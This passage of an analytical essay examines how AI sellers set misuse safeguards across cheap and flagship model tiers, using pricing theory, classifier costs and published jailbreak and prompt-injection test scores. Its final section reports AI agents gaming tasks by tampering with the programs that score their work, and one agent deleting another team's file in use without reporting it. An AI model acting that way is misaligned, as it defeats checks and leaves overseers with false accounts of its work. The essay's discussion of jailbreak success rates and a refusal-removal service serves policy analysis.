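The externality also changes how we should judge a seller that uses restrictions to keep security companies off the cheap tier. In that example, the seller put 3 units on the student version and 1 on the top version. Security companies value a unit at 1, so with e = 4 the efficient levels are 6 units for the student version and 5 for the top version. The student version's third unit looked wasteful when only buyers and the seller counted, but it is useful once outsiders count too. Even so, the student version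 is 3 units short of its efficient level and the top version is 4 short.

### More capable models and larger numbers of users

So far e has been the same on both tiers. If e is instead half of capability, as in the earlier example, it is 2 for the student version and 4 for the top version. The efficient safeguard levels are then 4 and 7. The seller still provides 1 and 3, so the shortfalls are 3 and 4, and the top version now has the larger one.

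This ranking depends on how quickly harm rises with capability. In the example, the shortfalls are equal if e is a quarter of capability. If harm rises more slowly than that, the cheap tier has the larger shortfall. The calculation also takes capability as given. A planner who could choose capability might prefer a less capable flagship, because extra capability brings extra harm.

These shortfalls are per customer, and cheap tiers usually have many more customers. The value lost on each customer is half the square of the shortfall, which is 4.5 for a student and 8 for a law firm. If there were nine students for every law firm, the seller would make the student version both more capable and better protected, because it would have fewer law firms to keep from switching to it. In this example the two changes cancel out, and each student's shortfall remains 3. The total loss is 40.5 on the nine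 students and 8 on the law firm, so the cheap tier does about five times as much damage even though each law firm is less adequately protected.

Cheap tokens have a similar effect. Tsoy assumes that accidents rise in proportion to the number of tokens used. If so, at OpenAI's standard prices, an Astra token would have to be eighty times as harmful as a Luna token for a dollar spent on each to do equal damage. The gap may well be that large for building exploits, where Luna's attempts were hopeless, but that is hard to believe for scam messages. For fraud, then, the cheap tier is the greater worry because a dollar buys more tokens. Volume matters more than brilliance in work like that of one suspected ShinyHunters criminal, who downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and automatically searched them for passwords and keys left in the code.

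### Attackers choose the weakest model that will do the job

The calculations so far assume that each tier's safeguards protect outsiders separately. But an attacker refused by one model can try another. If every model on the menu is capable enough for the attack, the weakest safeguards determine how well everyone is protected.

Suppose outsiders gain 4 per customer for each unit of the lowest safety level. The seller provides 1 unit in the student version and 3 in the top version, so outsiders gain nothing from the top version's two extra units. Without screening, the lowest level would be 2, so weakening the student version halves outsiders' protection. Someone who counted everyone's interests would provide 6.5 units in both versions, because the average buyer values a unit at 2.5 and outsiders value it at 4.

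In practice, not every model is capable enough for every attack. If only Astra can write a particular exploit, it doesn't matter how easily an attacker can bypass Luna's safeguards. But almost any model can write a phishing email, including open-weight models that an attacker can run without a classifier. As cheap models improve, their safeguards will matter for more kinds of attack.

The weakest suitable model may also belong to another company. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, describes what happens after a refusal as a race between the attacker finding a model they can jailbreak and the attacker giving up or attracting attention. FAR.AI found very large differences in how well four companies' leading models resisted the same attacks. If a rival's equally capable model is easy to jailbreak, strengthening Luna's safeguards gives outsiders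 only limited protection. This weakens the case for any one company to pay for better safeguards on its own, although switching models still takes attackers time and gives someone another chance to catch them.

Anthropic's record of misuse suggests that less protected models are good enough for serious attackers. The recorded cases, which the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Only one, a case of illicit copying, involved Fable or a Mythos-class model. The users included a group whose methods and targets Anthropic considers consistent with Russian state espionage. That group targeted more than 20 organisations and had AI agents rewrite its malware whenever security products detected it.

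Anthropic credits Fable's safeguards for its absence from the hacking cases. But Fable was on general sale for less than three months of the period. The cases also aren't a representative sample, because Anthropic chose them for being notable and can't report misuse it didn't notice. Price is a poor explanation for at least some of the pattern, since criminals using stolen keys don't pay for their usage.

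Attackers also combine models. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reports that a group of Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT to research and refine automated phishing that they wanted to run on DeepSeek, a Chinese model. OpenAI also confirmed that it had disrupted an attacker that Anthropic had described in its own report. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says that attackers may use different models at different stages. An attacker could use a flagship for the difficult but innocent-looking part of a job and a model with weak safeguards for the openly criminal part. Flagship safeguards would then do some good only if they could detect the criminal purpose behind the innocent-looking part.

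Honest customers face a version of this problem when a flagship model delegates some of its work to cheaper models. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) found that the safety of the whole system depends largely on the safety of its weakest model.

### What happens when buyers care about outsiders

Economists have studied similar problems with polluting products. Burani and Mantovani (2024), in *Environmental policies with green network effect and price discrimination*, model a green firm and a dirtier rival that each sell a range of qualities, as in Mussa and Rosen's theory. The firms know how much each buyer values quality, so they don't have to leave buyers an information rent. They still choose inefficient qualities, partly because they differentiate their products to soften price competition. Neither the firms nor their customers account for the harm from pollution. An emissions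 tax that reflects this harm makes the qualities efficient, but a subsidy for green purchases is also needed to get each buyer to the right firm.

Customers' concern for outsiders is an unreliable substitute for the tax, because it helps when it is widespread but can backfire when only the best customers have it. In the worked example, suppose law firms care about outsiders and so will pay 4 for a unit of safeguards instead of 3. The seller raises the top version's level from 3 to 4 but lowers the student version's from 1 to zero. Law firms are now more reluctant to buy a badly protected version, so the seller gains more by making the student version worse. If attackers choose that version, outsiders have no protection. If students cared equally and would pay 3, the student version's level would be 2 and the top version's would be 4.

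Competition between firms can produce a similar result. Marini, Tarola and Thisse (2022), in *When is Environmentalism Good for the Environment?*, find that if the greener product is also the better one, environmental concern lets its maker charge more, so more customers buy the dirtier product and pollution rises. Concern reduces pollution if the dirtier product is the better one. Lambertini, Mantovani and Vergari (2020), in *Green Monopoly and Downward Leapfrogging*, assume that the higher-quality firm pollutes more. In their model, strong enough concern leaves only the green firm in the market and can substitute for regulation.

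It isn't obvious which of these markets AI resembles. Fable's strict safeguards make it look like the green product, but without them it would be the most dangerous of Anthropic's models on general sale, and in that respect it is more like the high-quality polluter.

### How much of the harm sellers already bear

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then at OpenAI, made an early argument in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that AI companies would invest too little in protecting outsiders. They thought the usual reasons for making products safe (customer demand, liability law and regulation) were all weaker for AI than for most products. Customers can't easily judge how safe a system is, and many of the people it might harm aren't customers. For instance, biased software for assessing defendants before trial harms the accused more than the buyer.

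Askell and colleagues were especially worried about races to release a system first. A company that cut its safety work to move faster would pressure its rivals to do the same, and all of them could end up with riskier systems than they wanted. Competition has the opposite effect on Tsoy's travel agencies, largely because they pay for their own accidents and gain an advantage by preventing them.

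The *International AI Safety Report 2026* repeats much of this argument seven years later. It adds that responsibility for harm is spread among model developers, application builders and users, so it is unclear how well existing liability law will work. The same problem arises with harm that an AI system causes on its own. In the economic model in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), each investor in AI capacity allows for its own possible losses from misaligned AI but takes their probability as given.

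But AI companies do spend money on protecting outsiders. OpenAI and Anthropic have built elaborate safeguards against requests such as those for help with nerve gas, even though few customers would pay extra for a model that refuses them and many dislike the false alarms. A seller that cared only about its customers' willingness to pay would have little reason to build these safeguards. Lawsuits, damage to its reputation and the threat of regulation all make a company bear some of the harm itself. Askell and colleagues also point out that the people who run AI companies and work at them care about more than profit, and the paper treats the purely profit-driven company as a worst case.

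In the worked example, with e back at 4 on both tiers, suppose the seller bears half of the harm to outsiders. Each unit of safeguards then saves it 2, so it raises the level from 1 to 3 on the student version and from 3 to 5 on the top version. The shortfalls drop from 5 to 3 and from 4 to 2, respectively. If the seller bears all of the harm, it provides 5 and 7. The top version is then efficient and the student version is one unit short, which is Mussa and Rosen's original distortion. So the more of the external harm sellers already bear, the larger the share of any remaining shortfall that comes from screening on the cheap tiers.

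The share of the harm that a company bears probably depends on the kind of harm. A company can't pay out more than it has, so one with $100 billion that caused $1 trillion of damage would cover at most a tenth of it. That limit matters most for the flagship, if it is the model most likely to contribute to a catastrophe. At the other extreme, no one may trace an ordinary scam to the model that wrote the messages, especially if the scammer used several. Reputation and liability should work best for harms in between, which are serious enough to make the news and can be traced to a particular company.

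Even there, the pressure seems to leave companies a lot of freedom. The four companies whose models FAR.AI tested compete in much the same market and have similar reasons to fear lawsuits and bad publicity. But two of them sold leading models that were far easier to jailbreak than those of the other two, although defences already existed against every weakness FAR.AI found.

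## Whether buyers want safeguards, can see them, and what they cost to run

The values in the worked examples, 2 per unit of safeguards for students and 3 for law firms, are assumptions. Nobody seems to have measured σ for an AI company's real customers. But researchers have studied how people react to refusals, businesses buy filters at public prices, and Anthropic has published what its classifiers cost to run. This evidence gives some idea of which way a seller would want to distort a cheap tier, and how far.

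### How users react to refusals

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, measured how often refusals won in nearly 50,000 of these contests. Normal answers won 36 percent of the time, while refusals on ethical grounds won 8 percent. Refusals for technical reasons, such as having no access to live data, won 16 percent, so voters apparently objected to the moral judgement as well as to the missing answer. They were more forgiving when the request was plainly harmful or the refusal engaged with it in some detail.

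People give up nothing by voting, so whether they leave is better evidence of what they want. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model will sometimes refuse a prompt and sometimes answer a nearly identical one. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used this as a natural experiment, comparing how often users sent another message in the two cases. The data gave precise estimates for 13 combinations of a model and a set of conversations. In seven of them, a refusal cut the share of users who continued by 3 to 17 percentage points. In the other six there was no clear effect. A simpler comparison would have overstated the effect, because people who send risky prompts tend to leave early whatever the answer. For a model called Koala-13b, the raw gap was 21 points and the adjusted gap was 3.

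Some users will even accept a worse model to avoid refusals. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, found that proprietary models gave better answers than open-source ones but refused more often, which let open-source models compete for risky prompts. People who switch to avoid refusals give up capability for fewer safeguards, so their σ must be negative.

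None of this shows what a paying business wants. Kireyev's conversations come from research platforms that attract enthusiasts and testers, and the models are old. The theory also depends on the difference between high and low buyer types, while these studies mostly report averages. Kireyev does show that groups can differ a lot. With the same version of GPT-4o, a refusal reduced continued use by 7.6 points in general traffic but only 2.9 in a pool selected for risky prompts. Users who continue aren't always satisfied, either. In the risky pool for GPT-3.5-turbo, 78 percent of the non-empty messages that followed a refusal repeated or escalated the refused request.

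People's reactions also depend on how a model refuses. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 people judge 3,840 pairs of requests and responses. Giving general information without the actionable details cut negative perceptions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. A company could therefore make a safeguard less unpopular while still withholding the dangerous details.

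How much all this affects σ depends on how often honest customers meet a refusal. Anthropic's latest published classifiers refuse about 0.05 percent of harmless requests, or 50 in 100,000. Even if each of those refusals had the largest effect Kireyev found, only about nine more users would break off. This estimate is rough because people with harmless requests may take a refusal worse than people with risky ones. But it suggests that σ for these classifiers is only slightly below zero for a typical customer, though it would be much lower for a virologist whose ordinary questions resemble forbidden ones.

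### What businesses say they want and what they buy

Surveys of business buyers look more encouraging, but they mostly measure demand for data privacy and security, not for safeguards against misuse. In a survey commissioned by Kong (2025), which sells software for managing connections to AI models, 31 percent of respondents named security and data privacy compliance as their top factor in choosing a supplier. The research firm Futurum reports that 51 percent of organisations select AI suppliers on data handling and privacy controls, compared with 45 percent on price. A company can care a lot about who sees its data and still want a model that never refuses. Privacy can even conflict with safeguards, because monitoring for misuse usually requires the AI company to keep its customers' conversations.

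Sellers seem to care less about safeguards than buyers do. Lee (2026) reports in *AI Vendor Race*, published by the research firm Gartner, that technology chief executives rank AI security and risk lowest among their urgent priorities. Lee advises them to build better guardrails because doing so speeds up sales.

Purchases are better evidence than surveys, though they are mixed. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells filters called Bedrock Guardrails separately from the models and charges by the amount of text they check. Customers can also use them with models hosted elsewhere, including those of OpenAI and Google, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock pricing*. Microsoft sells a similar metered service. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025) describes tiers for the filters, including a new one that handles misspellings better and supports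 up to 60 languages. Businesses that pay for such filters in addition to any safeguards the model already has must have a positive σ, at least for some uses.

By contrast, Abliteration.ai launched in September 2026 with open-weight models whose trained refusals it has permanently removed, Mills (2026) reports in *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month*. It also offers audit logs and lets customers set their own rules for redacting text or escalating a conversation. Even buyers who want no refusals seem to be people who may want some control over the output. The AWS and Abliteration.ai products show that both kinds of demand exist, but these sources include no sales figures from either company, so the size of each is unclear.

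The same company can want safeguards for one use and not for another. A bank wants strong filters on its public chatbot to protect its reputation, but its security team wants a model that will write attacks to test the bank's defences. The bank trusts these employees and can discipline them, so a filter gives it little protection and interrupts their work.

Suppose the bank values a unit of safeguards at 3 for the chatbot and at −1 for the security team, and uses the model equally for both. If it has to accept the same level everywhere, it will pay only 1 per unit on average, so it seems to care little about safeguards. If it can buy filters separately for each use, it will pay 3 per unit for the chatbot and buy none for the security team. The theory assigns each buyer a single σ, but σ depends on the use. A seller that sorts customers by size or budget will therefore often misjudge which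 safeguards they want.

### Safeguards that buyers can't see

A seller can steer customers to more expensive versions only with differences they notice. Michael Spence's *Consumer Misperceptions, Product Failure and Producer Liability* (1977) models buyers who misjudge how likely a product is to fail. If their beliefs barely respond to improvements, a firm that makes its product more reliable bears the cost but can't recover it through a higher price. Competition doesn't solve this, because a rival with a safer product has the same trouble charging for it.

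In the worked example, let k be the share of a safeguard's value that buyers perceive. A student will then pay 2k for a unit of safeguards, and a law firm will pay 3k. With equal numbers of students and law firms, the seller sets the safeguard level at k in the student version and 3k in the top version. If we count only the effects on buyers and the seller, the efficient levels are still 2 and 3.

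| Share of value that buyers perceive | Student version | Top version | Shortfall on student version | Shortfall on top version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (k = 1) | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Half (k = 0.5) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| None (k = 0) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

As safeguards become harder to see, the gap between the tiers closes and protection weakens on both. When buyers can't see safeguards at all (k = 0), the top version has the larger shortfall, which is the reverse of Mussa and Rosen's result. Equal protection on two tiers is therefore reassuring only if the protection is also strong.

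AI buyers notice a safeguard's drawbacks, such as refusals, more easily than its benefits, such as the attacks it prevents. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 599 people, which suggests that users give a model little credit for refusing to answer. Participants saw correct answers, false answers and refusals. They preferred false answers to refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. They also didn't consider a system's answers more accurate if it sometimes refused than if it never did. The refusals were for lack of knowledge, so reactions to safety refusals could differ.

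Customers sometimes can't tell that a system has refused their request. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) found that DeepSeek's system often returns an error message calling a blocked request invalid, even though they had formatted their requests correctly. They found this while building AI Watchman, which tracks refusals on more than 400 social issues. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* reports that AI Watchman can detect policy changes that companies never announced. So outsiders can observe a good deal, but only with repeated, systematic testing.

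Few customers do that. In a survey of business buyers that Fortune (2026) describes, a third said their main obstacle was a lack of capacity to research and test new tools. Feldmann and Gosain (2026) sent the same sensitive statements to ChatGPT and Gemini through their websites and through the interfaces that developers use, and found stricter moderation on the websites. A company that tests a model in the ChatGPT window could therefore overestimate the protection in the product it later builds. Companies may also fail to notice restrictions they don't want. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* warns that businesses may inadvertently pass on a model's refusals to criticise certain governments.

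### How much public scores tell buyers

AI companies publish many safety scores, but these often leave out the safeguards that differ between tiers. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 for disallowed content and jailbreaks without the classifiers that protect the models in use, so those scores measure only refusal training. OpenAI also replayed past ChatGPT conversations to forecast how often a new model would give unsafe answers in ordinary use. It predicted, for example, that 8.6 of every 100,000 Sol responses would break OpenAI's harassment policy. This forecast is more useful to buyers, but OpenAI published it only for Sol, so they can't use it to compare Sol with Luna.

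Buyers have begun to get independent safety scores. On December 1, 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis launched a Safety Index intended to help buyers choose models. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) explains that the index combines five evaluations and rewards a model for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, with more weight on the refusals. The company tests proprietary models through their makers' own services, so any safety classifiers those services run can affect the score. It tests open-weight models without safety classifiers, since an attacker could run them that way.

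The index covers harms that nearly everyone condemns, including hacking, weapons and the abuse of children. It leaves out bias, manipulation and data privacy, the subject business buyers mention most. Because it scores responses to requests, it can't show whether a company would spot a pattern across an account's conversations and close the account. It is also too new for anyone to know whether buyers will act on it.

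If they do, the table above suggests that everyone gets more protection, but the seller gains a reason to limit safeguards in the cheap version. Going from no visibility to full visibility raises safeguards from 0 to 1 in the student version and from 0 to 3 in the top version. Good public scores would therefore make Mussa and Rosen's distortion possible, where previously the seller neglected safeguards in every version.

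### One-off costs and running costs

Companies pay for training and most testing once per model, however many people use it. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent over 700,000 GPU hours (in Nvidia A100 equivalents) on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. At an assumed $2 an hour, that is about $1.4 million. Spread over 100 trillion tokens, it comes to 1.4 cents per million tokens, a small fraction of even Luna's price. OpenAI continues the searches after release, which adds to the cost, but the cost doesn't grow with each request.

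Classifiers add to the cost of each request, though much less than they used to. Anthropic's first system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), added 23.7 percent to the computing needed to run the model, even though its designers had saved money by building the classifiers from the small Claude 3.5 Haiku instead of the larger Sonnet.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, then tried a single classifier that reads each answer together with the request. It was harder to bypass but cost 50 percent more. Next, they put a cheaper classifier in front, which passed only about a tenth of traffic to the expensive one. Along with other engineering improvements, this cut the cost to 27.8 percent of the original system's. Finally, they replaced the front classifier with a linear probe, a simple calculation on the model's internal activity, which passed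 on about 5.5 percent of traffic and cut the cost to 3.5 percent of the original. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the final system's overhead at roughly 1 percent on Claude Opus 4 traffic.

The probe itself costs almost nothing to run. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that on a Google model with 27 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), it would need about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, some 20,000 times as many. If OpenAI's activation classifiers resemble Anthropic's probe, their running cost is a poor explanation for OpenAI's decision to leave them off Luna. Luna already has the safety reasoner, which probably costs much more to run. More plausible reasons are the effort of building and tuning the classifiers for another model and the extra conversations they would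 send to the safety reasoner.

The second stage of Anthropic's system adds a larger share to the cost of running a small model. It uses a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and checking a conversation costs about the same whichever model produced it. Opus 4 cost fifteen times as much per token as Haiku 4.5. If prices roughly follow costs, a system that adds 1 percent to the cost of running Opus 4 would add about 15 percent for Haiku. Another estimate puts the increase for Haiku at only about 5.5 percent, assuming that a Haiku-sized classifier checks 5.5 percent of its conversations and that checking a conversation costs as much as producing it.

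### Filter prices and token prices

The same problem is more extreme for a business that buys its filters. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%* (2024) announced an 80 percent cut in the price of content filters, to $0.15 per 1,000 text units of up to 1,000 characters each. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock* gives the example of a support chatbot that answers a 200-character question with a 1,500-character reply. Each exchange uses three text units, one for the question and two for the reply, so filtering 1,000 exchanges costs $0.45.

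At about four characters per token, each exchange has 50 input tokens and 375 output tokens. The table compares the filter's cost with OpenAI's current standard prices for its cheapest model and its flagship. The lower rows add 1,000 tokens of hidden reasoning to each exchange. The customer pays for these tokens as output but doesn't need to filter them.

| For 1,000 exchanges | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6.2 Astra |
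|---|---|---|
| Tokens | $0.19 | $15.40 |
| Content filters | $0.45 | $0.45 |
| Filters as a share of token cost | 234% | 2.9% |
| Tokens, with hidden reasoning | $0.69 | $55.40 |
| Filters as a share of token cost | 65% | 0.8% |

A filter that adds little to the bill for Astra can cost more than twice as much as Luna itself. Having AWS also block topics the business chooses doubles the cost of filtering.

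AWS also hosts cheaper filters called gpt-oss-safeguard, two open-weight OpenAI models that check text against a policy the customer writes. The smaller one costs $0.07 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million output tokens. Checking 1,000 of these exchanges with a 1,000-token policy and 100-token verdicts would cost about $0.12. That is more than 60 percent of the price of Luna's tokens without hidden reasoning, but less than 1 percent of Astra's. These are retail prices, which presumably include a profit, so an AI company checking its own traffic would pay less.

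### The sign and size of the distortion

Screening reduces the safeguards on the student version by

k(μ/(1 − μ))(σ_H − σ_L)

compared with what the seller would supply if it could tell buyers apart. The sign depends on which group values the safeguard more, and the size depends partly on how much of it they notice. Neither is the same for every safeguard.

Content filters for a business's own customers are the best candidate for a downward distortion. Businesses with a public chatbot probably value these filters more than students do, and can find out whether a tier includes them. But a business that finds Luna's filters too weak can buy AWS's for $0.45 per 1,000 exchanges. Leaving filters off Luna therefore can't raise what that business would pay for Astra by more than $0.45, or about 3 percent of its $15.40 token bill without hidden reasoning. With the cheaper filter, the limit is under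 1 percent. OpenAI can gain less by withholding its own filters when other companies sell more good ones.

For classifiers that block help with weapons or hacking, the sign is more likely negative, so a seller would want to put more of them on the cheap tier than that tier's buyers would choose. The effect is small because most customers rarely trigger these classifiers. It could be large where many of the best customers are security companies or biology laboratories, but only if the seller can charge them for looser classifiers, which a trusted-access programme with no price premium doesn't do.

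Monitoring and activation classifiers are nearly invisible to honest customers, so k is close to zero and screening has little to distort. The seller's main reason to weaken them is to save money. The saving per exchange is similar on every tier, but a cheap model in a price war brings in much less revenue to cover the cost. In the example without hidden reasoning, a check that costs two cents per 1,000 exchanges takes about a tenth of Luna's revenue and about a thousandth of Astra's.

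## What tests of cheaper and more expensive models show

A company's list of safeguards shows which protections each tier has, but not how well they work. To measure that, testers must send the same harmful requests to a cheap model and an expensive one and count how often each one helps. OpenAI publishes such scores for several tiers, and outside testers have begun to as well. In most of these tests, OpenAI's cheaper models refuse about as reliably as its expensive ones.

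### What a fair comparison needs

The two models should come from the same developer and generation, since a difference in either can affect the results more than price does. They should get the same prompts at the same reasoning setting, which controls how long a model works on a problem before it answers.

The tester should also record the prices, because "cheap" covers a wide range and prices change. Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, lists Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at $3.75 per million output tokens until the end of 2026 and $7.50 after that. Even the lower price is 7.5 times GPT-6 Luna's price.

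The test should also include the safeguards that real customers encounter. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested several configurations of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version with the biology classifiers off rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening, while every version with full production safeguards refused them. The same flagship could therefore have ranked near the top or the bottom, depending on the configuration tested. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request in that test.

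Testers should run both models at about the same time, because companies adjust safeguards after release without renaming the model. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) tracks how models respond to 542 expert-written biology prompts, some of which a model should refuse for general users and others it should answer. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 46 percent of the hazardous prompts in one run and 74 percent in a later one. The model itself refused the prompts in the first run, while a classifier made nearly all the refusals in the second. Someone who tested a cheap model before such a change and an expensive one after it could mistake the change for a difference between tiers.

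A model's name isn't a reliable guide to its safeguards either. OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna for ChatGPT in August, but it said that people using them in Codex, its coding product, stayed on the July versions. ChatGPT also has its own protections, such as limits for teenagers, which may partly explain why Feldmann and Gosain found stricter moderation on the website than through the developer interface.

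Even a well-measured gap doesn't prove that a company degraded its cheap model on purpose. A smaller model may be worse at recognising disguised harmful requests, and testers can measure a tier's actual safeguards but not the level that would be efficient for it. A gap would be stronger evidence of deliberate degradation if it involved a safeguard that the company already had and could extend to the cheap tier at almost no cost.

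### OpenAI's scores for Sol, Terra and Luna

OpenAI's tests of the GPT-5.6 family meet several of these conditions. They cover three models from one generation, released together at three prices. When Franzen compared prices two months after the release, output tokens from Sol cost nearly 17 times as much as those from Luna. The table gives OpenAI's scores as percentages, where higher is always better.

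| Test | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe responses to severe biology requests | 94.3 | 95.0 | 94.6 |
| Safe responses to dual-use biology requests | 91.1 | 91.1 | 92.6 |
| Harmless biology requests not wrongly refused | 98.9 | 97.8 | 98.9 |
| Resistance to prompt injection through connected apps | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| Resistance to prompt injection through search and function calls | 91.0 | 94.6 | 89.7 |

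The biology scores show no sign that the cheaper tier has weaker safeguards. Luna did best on dual-use requests, which involve knowledge with both legitimate and dangerous uses, and slightly better than Sol on severe ones. The differences are small enough to be chance. The three scores for severe requests are within 0.7 points of each other. If each test had 500 prompts, a score of about 95 percent would have a margin of error of two points either way.

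Luna and Sol scored equally well on harmless requests, which also counts against the view that sellers add extra restrictions to cheap tiers. A company using refusals to push customers toward its more expensive model would want Luna to turn away more legitimate biologists than Sol does.

Prompt injection is a better test of Mussa and Rosen's theory, because resisting it protects the customer, who might pay for that protection. The theory predicts that the flagship, Sol, will resist attacks best, followed by the mid-priced Terra and then Luna. Terra did best: 5.4% of attacks through search and function calls succeeded against it, compared with 9.0% against Sol and 10.3% against Luna. If each model faced 500 attacks, Terra's lead would be too large to attribute to chance, but the gap between Sol and Luna would not. Terra's lead makes it unlikely that the company was reserving its best protection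 for the flagship.

A model's age made more difference than its tier. GPT-5.4 Thinking, an earlier OpenAI model, let through 30.3% of these attacks, nearly three times Luna's rate.

The biology scores measure only the model's own response, so they don't reflect Luna's lack of activation classifiers. In describing the prompt-injection tests, OpenAI doesn't say whether any other safeguards were running.

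The biology tests mainly compare refusal training, much of which a company can reuse from one model to the next. OpenAI says in *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* (2026) that it trained those two models with "similar methods" to Astra. The theory predicts the smallest gap for safeguards that are cheap to copy. Equal refusals are therefore good news for Luna's users but weak evidence about safeguards that cost money to build or run for each tier.

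Developers' own scores can also be wrong. In September, OpenAI corrected its health scores for GPT-6 Astra because it had misconfigured the test.

### Free and paying ChatGPT users

Comparing the August versions of GPT-5.6 comes closer to everyday use, since Plus and Pro subscribers got Sol and free users evidently got Luna. OpenAI tested each model's safety at its lowest reasoning setting, which accounts for the vast majority of use, but again without the safeguards around the model.

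The published scores cover text, images, teenage users and long conversations with simulated people in distress. Sol did better on 11 of the 21 scores and Luna on 10, about the split chance would produce. The two largest gaps both favoured Luna. It gave acceptable responses to 86.5 percent of prompts involving gore, compared with 76.5 percent for Sol, and to 97.4 percent of prompts involving sexual content, compared with 91.4 percent. ChatGPT users may not notice the second gap, because OpenAI applies a further filter to graphic sexual content there.

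Luna, the free tier, was less accurate than Sol. On HealthBench Professional, a test of how well models help clinicians, Sol scored 54.0 and Luna 44.1. OpenAI also measured factual errors on three sets of difficult prompts. Sol's error rate was about 60 percent lower than that of the previous default, GPT-5.5 Instant, on all three sets. Luna's was more than 60 percent lower on medical, legal and financial questions but only about 30 percent lower on the other two sets.

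In the pricing model, accuracy is part of capability, not safeguards, but a wrong answer about a drug can hurt someone even if the AI refuses dangerous requests. For most free users, wrong answers are probably a bigger risk than failures to refuse. Still, Luna's health score was higher than that of the model it replaced, which scored 38.4, so free users were better off than before.

In October, both tiers got worse at discouraging emotional reliance among users under 18, which OpenAI tests by checking, for instance, that its models don't present themselves as a substitute for real relationships. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published on October 7, reports that Luna scored 73.4 percent, down from 92.7 percent for its August predecessor. Sol scored 77.0 percent, down from 92.1 percent. The failure rate therefore rose from about 7 to 27 percent on Luna and from about 8 to 23 percent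 on Sol.

The test left out an extra classifier that OpenAI uses for teenagers, so the full product may do better. Luna's larger fall gives some support to the worry that free users get weaker safeguards. But each model dropped by at least 15 points and they ended up only 3.6 points apart, so a parent who paid for Sol would have avoided little of the decline.

Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, reports that Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media for families, tested ChatGPT for Teens and found that its promised guardrails weren't working. This finding concerns teenagers' protection in general, not the difference between tiers.

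### How well the tiers resist attack

A model that refuses plain requests may still comply if someone keeps trying. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, measures how often jailbreaks get a model to help with chemical or biological weapons. The table, taken from its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, shows the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

| Type of weapon | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6.2 Sol | Gemini 4 Neon |
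|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 1.4% | 2.3% | 5.7% |
| Biological | 2.9% | 3.3% | 6.2% |

Astra and Sol are useful to compare because OpenAI released them on the same day and charges four times as much for Astra. Astra's safeguards were slightly harder to break. We would expect this difference if OpenAI held back protection on cheaper tiers, but also if it matched safeguards to capability, because Astra could do more harm.

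A small difference in success rate per attempt can mean a large difference in cost per success. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need about 71 tries on average to get help with chemical weapons from Astra and about 43 from Sol. If each try used the same number of tokens, a try on Sol would cost a quarter as much, so getting this help from Astra would cost six to seven times as much as getting it from Sol. Real attempts aren't independent, because a trick that has failed twice will probably fail again, and an account with dozens of blocked requests is likely to attract attention. The calculation also ignores how useful the answers are, and a poor answer from a cheap model may not be worth even its lower price.

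The pattern doesn't continue into the cheaper tiers. Gray Swan ran a public contest from November 16 to 27 in which people tried to break 24 models without knowing which one they were attacking. GPT-6.1 Terra, which costs half as much as Sol and an eighth as much as Astra, was the hardest to break, with 0.3 percent of attempts succeeding. Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest, at 11.4 percent.

The contest rates aren't comparable with those in the table, because the attacks were different. GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale a day after the contest began, so it may not have been among the 24. Still, an earlier Terra also had the best result in its family on OpenAI's prompt-injection test. Two strong results for a mid-priced model don't fit well with a policy of keeping the best protection for the flagship.

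### Cheating by AI agents

Gray Swan also measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for instance by tampering with the program that scores their work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, which uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

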